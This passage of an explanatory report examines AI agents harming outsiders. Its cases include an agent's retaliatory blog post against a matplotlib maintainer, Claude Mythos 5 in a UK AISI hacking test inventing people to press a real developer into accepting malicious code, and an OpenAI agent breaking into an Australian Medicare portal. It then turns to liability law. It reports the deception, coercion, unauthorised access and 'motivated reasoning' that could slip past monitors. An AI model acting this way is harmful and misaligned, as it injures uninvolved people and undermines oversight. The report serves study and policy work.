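Criminals hired strangers for parts of their schemes long before AI agents existed. A money mule receives stolen money and passes it on, which makes it harder to trace. Some mules know what they are doing, some think they have found a job handling payments, and some have doubts but prefer not to ask. One RentAHuman listing offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account at a financial company, which Mehta and Deshkumar call textbook recruitment of money mules. The listing attracted 35 applications, but we can't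 tell how many applicants understood what it was.

Their paper also cites research from 2011 and 2012 that found about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace for freelance work, involved some kind of abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk. Other services sold solutions to CAPTCHA puzzles for as little as $1 per thousand. A person solving those puzzles all day may well suspect that the customers are doing something wrong, but can hardly know what each puzzle protects, because the puzzles all look alike.

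The share of abusive jobs on Freelancer.com was higher than either figure for RentAHuman. The studies used different definitions and are many years apart, so this doesn't mean that a marketplace for agents is safer. Still, the Freelancer.com jobs show that abuse of paid strangers doesn't require AI, and some of the abuse on RentAHuman would probably have appeared on any new site with little moderation.

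These precedents are stronger evidence that people will do such work than that they don't understand it. Many of these workers are better described as incurious than unwitting. Somebody who opens a hundred accounts for a stranger has some reason to suspect that something is wrong. In the February sample, one requester wanted a worker to pose as someone else in job interviews and daily meetings, and demanded "discretion and confidentiality at all times". A worker who took that job would know that it involved deceiving an employer.

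An agent mainly reduces the requester's effort. A person running a scheme has to write to each recruit, answer questions and check the results. According to JURIST's commentary, a machine could produce hundreds of small tasks in the time it takes someone to write an email. This helps less if the jobs go unfilled, as most on RentAHuman did. But RentAHuman was short of trustworthy, well-organised requesters rather than willing workers, and a more capable agent could be better organised and seem more trustworthy.

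### What makes a worker refuse?

Workers refuse some jobs to protect themselves. YeckehZaare cites research in which they weighed the pay against their privacy, the time involved, how much they trusted the requester and the risk that the requester would reject their work. Other experiments suggest that some workers avoid tasks that track them. These are all drawbacks for the worker, so they would give someone a reason to turn down a job that required a copy of their passport, but not an easy ten-minute job in a public square.

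His own data do not show that demanding jobs deter people. Listings that required more proof had slightly fewer applications for each place, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for how long each listing had been up. Obvious warning signs don't seem to deter people either. Among the listings that worried Mehta and Deshkumar, one for creating accounts drew 87 applications and one for help with login codes drew 79, compared with the median of 29. However, a similar job creating accounts drew only eight, and these are examples rather than averages. Applicants also haven't necessarily agreed to do the job, since they may want to hear more before deciding.

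An AI client can put people off by its behaviour. An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, which he said "gave me the ick". Most people would react the same way to a human who did this. The worker who assembled the gym for Andon's agent had guessed that his client was an AI and found it funny. Two cases are too few to show how workers in general feel about taking orders from a machine, but in both, the client's conduct seems to have mattered more than the fact that it was an AI.

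There is little research on whether people follow an AI's instructions for pay. The petition experiments are fairly close evidence, because a chat with a model got many people to take a small, real action. But those participants knew which cause they were signing for, and the model persuaded them rather than hiring them. Neither study of RentAHuman's listings observed workers deciding what to do.

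Researchers could test this without putting anybody at risk. They could post the same dull errand many times, such as counting the people who enter a building the researchers control. They would randomly vary whether the listing names a human or an AI as the client, and whether it gives a reassuring purpose, a troubling one or none. If people refuse the errand when the purpose is troubling but accept it as readily with no stated purpose as with a reassuring one, then a client can get a troubling errand done by hiding its purpose. The researchers should also record how many people ask what the errand is for, although asking helps only if the client answers honestly, and GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker who questioned it.

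## What have AI agents done to strangers through online platforms?

During 2026, agents with internet access also affected people who, unlike those who take paid errands from agents, had not agreed to do anything. These people included a volunteer programmer in February, the maintainer of a small software project in July, and the staff of an Australian government agency. No one has shown that an operator told an agent to harm any of them.

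### A rejected contribution

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to the library on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and a maintainer then accepts or closes the proposal. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change that might make the library slightly faster. The proposal answered a request labelled "Good first issue", which marks a task as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). According to PC Gamer, the request was open only to human contributors. Shambaugh closed the proposal because it was clearly AI-generated.

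The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which replied to the closure with a link to a blog post it had written. The post named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent kept posting about the dispute for a while. The blogger Matt writes in *Misaligned PRs* that it later apologised.

Shambaugh called the post a hit piece. He thought a person who came across it would probably be confused but could ask him about it or read the original exchange. He was less sure what another AI agent would do if it searched for his name and found the accusation.

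The press coverage then harmed Shambaugh in a different way when the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the episode containing quotes he had never written. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the journalists asked ChatGPT or something similar to collect quotes from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that it made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page. If he is right, the false quotes were an error, an unforeseen side effect of trying to produce a usable article.

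The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports, in a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator but not the people the agent might deal with. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after it published the attack.

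Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. If so, the agent damaged his reputation to get the code accepted. This fits what the agent did: it attacked him only after he closed the proposal, and it put the link where the other maintainers would see it. But an agent that only wanted to hurt him for refusing would probably have done the same.

Ward and colleagues' test could separate these explanations by checking whether the agent would still have published the post if its code had been certain to go into the library. An agent using the post as pressure would then have had no reason to publish it. If it still published, its goal may have been to harm Shambaugh, or the model may have been imitating the angry posts people write when a project turns them down. Running the test requires knowing which model wrote the post and what instructions it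 had, and the operator's habit of switching models makes that harder.

There is also some doubt about how much the agent did alone. Matt mentions a worry that people now pose as bots, though he thinks this one looked real. Most of what is known about the set-up comes from an anonymous operator, who would have an obvious reason not to admit asking for the attack. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether harm was a goal or a means, or even whether the aim was the agent's or the operator's.

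### A hacking test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has much better records of an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI let the agents use the open internet, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this as standard practice for measuring the most a model can do. Nobody specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that earlier models needed that instruction.

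In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that the target network got some of its software from GitHub. Adding malicious code to that software might give the model access to the network once the software was installed, a method known as a supply-chain attack. The model picked a project maintained by a real developer with no connection to the test.

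The agent submitted a change that contained malicious code, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. Another developer examined the code and publicly warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to add the malicious code again. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

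The maintainer never approved the code. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the test systems, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being vigilant. The maintainer still faced pressure from people who didn't exist, and at least one stranger spent time examining the code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

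A mistake in the exercise explains only part of this behavior. In some runs, the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent had no legitimate way to succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But AISI also saw agents target outsiders in runs where the agents had everything they needed.

The maintainer's false beliefs were clearly a means of getting the protected data. If Mythos 5 had been certain to get the data anyway, it would have had no reason to invent people or seek approval for the code. Hurting the maintainer does not appear to have been a goal, since he mattered only because he could approve the change. If he had approved it, other people who installed the software might also have been exposed, and any harm to them would have been a side effect.

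It is harder to say whether the model intended to deceive a real person. During the test it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were fictional, it was in roughly the position of Louis, who ran over a pedestrian without knowing it was his uncle. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

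### Telling the model that its target was real

AISI's researchers later investigated this by replaying the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed the misleading words that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

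They let Mythos 5 continue the task from each version. Another program, which had no internet access, simulated the websites' replies, so no real person was at risk. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when it continued the task, it kept attacking at the same rate as before, and even with all 16 pieces added it attacked in all 25 runs. The true rate at that level could be somewhat below 100%, but a rate much under 89% would be unlikely to produce 25 attacks in a row. The count includes runs in which the model was only preparing an attack.

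The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs. Facts about who would be hurt had not prevented any attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues still find the three attacks concerning, but note that an operator would usually put such a rule in the original instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary.

This weakens the defence that the model was merely mistaken. If the attack had depended on the model believing that the maintainer was fictional, evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. In the replays, the model still tried to reach the protected data by deceiving someone whom the summary described as real. The original run is less certain, because the model's summary at the time did call people personas.

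The model's answers show that it could predict the harm when asked, but not that it did so while choosing what to do. Among the models that attacked, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the harm may have been a side effect the model didn't foresee, or the model may have taken it into account without writing it down.

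When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, its reasoning was often poor. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model treated this as evidence that the maintainer was himself an AI planted for the exercise, although plenty of human programmers who use an assistant keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence didn't support this.

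Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training favoured reasoning that let the model finish its task. They had no access to details of the training, so this is a hypothesis. If they are right, reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to catch misconduct. Anthropic found that its monitoring software would probably have missed another Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

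Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though how many did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison answered yes and still often attacked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap, all of them made by Anthropic.

To find out how widespread the attacks were, the researchers also wrote 100 new simulated exercises and ran them several times with eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

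| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
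| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it had trouble with steps such as opening an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might complete those steps. A low attack rate is reassuring only if the model would also hold back when the attack was easy.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they detected the test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, and far more often in the newer models' runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may not show what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs its output correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

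### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

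Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal exists to publish statistics, which anyone can download without an account. The agent went beyond downloading figures and made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. OpenAI told the Australian authorities by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

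The direct effects seem to have been small. According to the government, as reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), there was no evidence of access to personal information or of a wider breach of the agency's network, though investigations were continuing. OpenAI likewise found no sign that the model had accessed patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. According to the headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), three other government systems were potentially compromised, but this does not establish that the agent entered them.

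Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised how long OpenAI took to report it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old runs, but the company didn't report it until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. In the meantime, the portal still had the security hole that OpenAI's agent had used, and its owner didn't know about it. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

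Breaking in was most likely a way to get the spending data. If the agent had been certain to get the figures, it would have had no reason to look for a way into the server. Nothing suggests that it was trying to harm Medicare or its patients. The work it caused for the agency was a side effect, because an investigation in Canberra would not help with a report on medicine spending.

The agent's actions give only limited evidence of what it foresaw. It had already failed to get restricted data from one institution that morning. It also created a test file, which is an odd step in looking up statistics but a natural way to check how much control one has over a server. So it probably had enough information to recognise that it shouldn't be there. But Information Age's timeline doesn't show how the agent reasoned, and an AI can recognise that a method works without predicting that the owner will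 object. OpenAI could learn more by replaying the task as AISI did, with a note in the results saying that the files were private. If the agent still accessed them, ignorance would be a poor explanation for its behaviour.

Finding the hole may even have helped Services Australia, which could then repair it. On the measure that Richens and colleagues use, this benefit wouldn't cancel a loss to someone else. The benefit also wasn't the agent's doing, since Services Australia learned of the hole only because people at OpenAI found the old run and reported it.

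### Which incidents become public

OpenAI keeps a public list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. By September 2026 it had posted notices on three incidents and nine further reports, according to the references in Järviniemi and colleagues' paper. Fortune counted 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. One notice concerns the July hacking of Hugging Face. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, a combination of models got into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was running a benchmark test of their hacking ability. LeCun blamed the hack on leaky sandboxes. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents.

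Which incidents appear in these lists depends on who searched and how thoroughly. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and reported three break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incidents as serious. AISI also rechecked its old tests and had scanned around 40,000 records by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

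The two rates are too far apart to describe the same thing. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, in a hard and sometimes faulty exercise with the filters off. Anthropic's four incidents among 9.2 million records amount to fewer than one in two million, but many of those records came from tasks that gave a model no reason to attack anyone. Neither figure measures how often an agent harms strangers while doing ordinary work for an ordinary business. Measuring that would require a random sample of such tasks and a check on what happened to the people the agents dealt with.

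Most operators don't have the staff or the records for such a search. Even OpenAI took almost two months to document the Medicare breach. The MJ Rathbun case became public without a search because the agent published its attack and its target, Shambaugh, had a blog. If the agent had sent the same accusations privately to Shambaugh's employer, he might never have found out why his manager had become less friendly.

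The searches also concentrate on hacking, which leaves traces that software can recognise, such as an unexpected internet address. A scan for break-ins would miss the bookshop agent's announcement about the novelist, because the agent sent it from the shop's own account, as the owner had set it up to do.

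## What can laws and safeguards do when there is no intent to find?

If the cyclist who broke her wrist outside the bookshop wants someone held responsible, a prosecutor would struggle to help her, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and perhaps nobody involved had one. A civil court, which awards compensation, can often leave that question aside and consider who was careless or supplied a faulty product.

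### Crimes and guilty minds

Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a state of mind that lawyers call mens rea, or a guilty mind. Depending on the crime, this may be an intention to cause the harm, knowledge of certain facts, or recklessness about a risk. Someone who takes your umbrella because she thinks it is hers hasn't committed theft, even though she has done the same thing as a thief.

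Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that English law treats an AI agent as property rather than as a person, so it has no guilty mind in law and can't be guilty of anything, however it reasons. This causes little difficulty when a human intends the crime. If the bookshop owner tells her agent to defraud the café's customers, she is guilty, and prosecutors can use her instructions as evidence.

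Someone who carries out a crime without knowing what they are part of is an innocent agent, and the law blames whoever knowingly used them. Krook cites an old English case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child but did not convict his wife, who knew nothing about the poison.

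The worker who hands out the bookshop agent's false cards outside the café is in a similar position to Saunders' wife. But the rule only works if someone further up the chain of instructions is guilty. This worker is acting for an agent that can't have a guilty mind, and the agent's owner wrote only "fill the seats".

A worker isn't always innocent. An English judge held in 1950 that a person who helps with a crime can be guilty only if they know at least the essential facts that make it a crime. Krook adds that deliberately avoiding those facts might count as knowing them. This could apply to someone who opens a hundred accounts for a stranger and deliberately doesn't ask why, but probably not to someone paid €9 to walk around a square in Porto.

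Encouraging a crime raises the same problem. If a man hears that someone intends to kill his wife and replies "oh goody", those words can be enough encouragement under English law to make him guilty too. A friend who deliberately gave Jaswant Singh Chail the encouragement his chatbot gave him could have faced charges, but the chatbot couldn't.

### Krook's scenarios

Krook describes several ways a crime could leave nobody to convict. In one, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people on a freelance site to register a company and organise meetings. The user is shocked to find out. In another, the user is anonymous, perhaps because they hid behind a shell company or ran a freely available model that needs no account. In a third, a user starts a team of agents that recruit other agents and human workers, and possibly none of them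 knows the whole plan. This table shows who he thinks would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | No | No | Only with knowledge of the crime |
| Anonymous user | No, because nobody can identify them | Unlikely | Only with knowledge of the crime |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Only with knowledge of the crime |

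He considers four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 possible outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one, its liability depends on things such as knowledge or negligence in ten, and it is not liable in nine. This count overstates the problem, because the AI agent is one of the four parties and accounts for five of the nine, and because a prosecutor needs only one guilty person per crime.

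An anonymous user who orders a crime through a shell company is also a different problem, because that person has criminal intent and the police just don't know who it is. Better records would help the police find out, but changing the rules on intent would not.

The pyramid scheme exposes a real gap in the law, because the user wanted something lawful and may not have known what the agent was doing. That gap may close once he discovers the scheme, because he then knows the essential facts. If he lets the agent carry on for another week and keeps the money, his innocence becomes much harder to believe. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, left it running for six days after the post appeared. That post may not have been a crime, but it is often easier to establish when an operator learned of the harm and what they did next than what the agent was trying to do.

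### Punishing people without proof of fault

Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability for both users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge. Strict liability makes someone responsible for a harm even if they neither intended it nor acted carelessly. He compares an agent to a dangerous animal, whose keeper has to pay for the harm it does after it escapes. He concedes that the rule probably wouldn't cover an agent that had never misbehaved, because its user wouldn't know it was dangerous.

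There is a reasonable case for making users pay. The bookshop owner profits from her agent, chooses its tools and can switch it off, whereas the cyclist can do none of these things. But a criminal conviction also marks someone as having done wrong, and an owner who took every sensible precaution hasn't. Under strict liability in civil law, she would pay for the cyclist's treatment without getting a criminal record, and she could insure against the cost.

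The case for strict liability is much weaker for workers, who usually know less than anyone else involved. Suppose one errand in a thousand is part of a crime, and a worker who unknowingly helps has to pay a $5,000 fine. The expected cost is 0.001 × $5,000 = $5 per errand. A worker who normally charges $25 could ask for $30, but would still have no way to tell which errand to turn down. The rule would make errands more expensive without making them much safer. It could also tempt the police to go after whoever is easiest to find. Krook himself points out that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only identifiable person.

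His detailed discussion of workers supports a milder rule, a duty to take reasonable care. For example, a worker should make enquiries before accepting a huge transfer of money at an agent's request. This rule makes more sense because it applies when there is a warning sign the worker could notice.

Krook also proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safety features (jailbreaking), though he recognises that researchers do this for good reasons. For developers, he draws on an Australian approach called systems intentionality, in which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and procedures, without having to find an executive who wanted the harm. A court could look at what the company tested before a release, and might consider evidence such as the lack of any test for sycophancy before OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

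He rejects punishing the AI. If a court bans one copy of an agent, its user can open a new chat window. Banning the whole model would also take it away from everyone who was using it properly.

### Carelessness instead of intent

Ayres and Balkin think the law can address harm caused by an AI without establishing what the AI intended, because it often holds people liable without proof of intent. A driver who hits someone while adjusting the radio, for example, has to pay damages even though she meant no harm. Courts compare her driving with what a reasonable person would have done, and Ayres and Balkin want the use of AI to be judged in a similar way.

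Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why a defendant's state of mind ever matters in law. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without this protection, people might keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. An AI program can't be scared into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. But strict rules could still discourage some operators from using AI to publish things worth reading.

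They also argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI in place of a human. If a shop assistant had announced the novelist as part of his job, the shop generally could not escape responsibility by saying that the owner never saw the post. In their view, the same is true when an AI agent writes the post. The owner could also be liable for choosing or supervising the agent badly, and the developer for designing it badly.

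Deciding what counts as careless is harder. A well-known formula says that leaving out a precaution is careless if

P × L > B

where P is the probability of the harm that the precaution would prevent, L is the size of the loss, and B is the cost of the precaution. Suppose an unchecked announcement has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that costs $20,000. The expected loss is $20. Reading the announcement first would take the owner five minutes, worth $5, so it was careless not to. But if the agent had sent 500 individually written emails with the same total risk, reading them at 30 seconds each would take over four hours and cost $250. The formula wouldn't require that, though it might require her to check a sample.

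Krook worries that developers will use this kind of reasoning to excuse almost anything, by arguing that a possible cure for cancer outweighs some harm along the way. Under the version of the formula used here, that defence fails unless taking the missing precaution would have prevented the cure. A court would need to decide whether a precaution such as a test for sycophancy would have cost too much, and the value of AI as a whole has little bearing on that.

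The most serious objection is that negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. JURIST's commentary argues that an agent with a broad goal can give an unlawful instruction that its operator never wrote and could not have predicted. This is true of the exact instruction, but courts don't usually require someone to foresee every detail of an accident. An owner who gives an agent a public account and tells it to fill a room could foresee that it might exaggerate, even if she couldn't foresee that the exaggeration would involve a novelist. As incidents become better known, operators will also find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected them.

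Krook describes an English rule under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts, as long as the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. A company that doesn't test for a particular kind of manipulation therefore has a better defence if few other developers test for it.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI didn't cause it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. The bookshop owner could therefore tell a Californian court that she had checked the announcement carefully, but she couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

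Gervais and Nay would keep the concept of intent but apply it selectively, using a list of factors to decide when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. Such evidence could include the replays in which Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking a software project after learning that its maintainer was real. But it is hard to produce, and a cyclist with a broken wrist does not have the full records, several models to compare and team of researchers that the UK AI Security Institute had.

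### Defective products

Under product liability law, victims don't have to prove even carelessness. A new European Union directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that it covers AI and other software and includes psychological harm. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the directive also gives claimants more access to evidence and lets courts presume some of what claimants would otherwise have to prove. This matters for AI because it is very hard for an injured person to examine a neural network.

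The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only about a third had published draft bills by June. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December, so the older rules would still cover an injury caused next year by an agent released in November.

If the bookshop were in the EU, the cyclist could sue under the directive, bringing her claim against the company that sold the agent. She would have to show, or persuade the court to presume, that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The claim would not depend on what the agent wanted. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. She might argue that people can expect an agent sold to shopkeepers not to invent celebrity guests. The company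 might reply that everyone knows language models make things up, and that it warned the owner to check.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for disappointment, so the guests who wasted an evening would probably get nothing under it. The directive doesn't replace national rules on contracts and fault, so the cyclist could still sue the owner for carelessness.

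American proposals are at an earlier stage. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a member of Congress from Massachusetts, has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. In November, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require the leading developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also create civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could set stricter rules.

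Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) adds that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability seems to cover the Medicare breach and the fake accounts that pressured a volunteer programmer. It is less clear whether it would cover the bookshop case, where 200 people chose to come and the crowd made a cyclist swerve. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December, so its sponsors can still settle this.

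### A ban that covers effects

Compensation comes after the harm, but the EU's AI Act bans some practices outright. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of substantially distorting how people behave. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

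The original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and lawmakers added the words "or the effect" during the negotiations to widen it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban has applied since February 2025. A 2026 amendment added two further bans, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

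The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* state that the ban can apply even if no human meant the system to manipulate anyone. One of their examples is a system that learns to manipulate people because it can exploit training on human feedback, as the therapy chatbot did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Another is a system that learns to deceive because deception improves its performance.

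The guidelines make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Under them, a model that makes something up by accident also may not count as using a deceptive technique, especially if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. This brings back a question much like that of intent. If the bookshop's agent invented the novelist by mistake, the false announcement may fall under the exception. If the agent had learned that famous names fill seats, the announcement looks like a deceptive technique. Readers saw the same words in either case, so an investigator would need something like Ward and colleagues' test to tell the two apart.

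A court might also put more weight on purpose than the guidelines do, because the Article itself contains the word "purposefully". The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The requirement of significant harm limits the ban more than any question of intent. A broken wrist might qualify, even though the cyclist never read the announcement, because harm to another person counts. A wasted evening almost certainly wouldn't qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that regulators should consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. An emotional appeal that is open and accurate remains lawful, so most of the persuasion in the experiments on political opinions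 would probably be legal, even though it worked better than the human experts' efforts.

### Developers' own rules on manipulation

Developers decide which risks to look for long before any court does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities that the company measures before releasing a model. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, and the revised list covered biological and chemical threats, hacking and AI self-improvement.

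OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet its new criteria, which reserved the list for risks of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would be sudden or impossible to undo. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

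Treating a persuasive chatbot differently from a recipe for a virus is sensible, but the criteria suit a single disaster better than the many small harms that unintended influence often causes. Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The old framework might not have caught the problem either, since a test of whether a model can change people's minds could easily miss one that agrees with them too much.

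Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. So this framework, too, mainly addresses users with bad intentions. In later experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, the company also included a condition in which nobody asked for manipulation, and found manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies. A developer could set that figure as a limit and check every new model against it.

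If the SAFE AI Act made safety frameworks compulsory, its effect would depend largely on what they had to contain. The sponsors' announcement mentions critical infrastructure and national security but not manipulation.

### Safeguards that look for bad intent

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate software that screens what users type. Both work best when the text shows the user's purpose, but even then they can fail. Krook cites a test in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks, and eight out of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Better training can make such failures less common, but it can't help a model detect a bad purpose in a request like "fill the seats", which has none.

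These safeguards also fail when somebody divides a bad purpose into innocent pieces, as the screening of job listings does.

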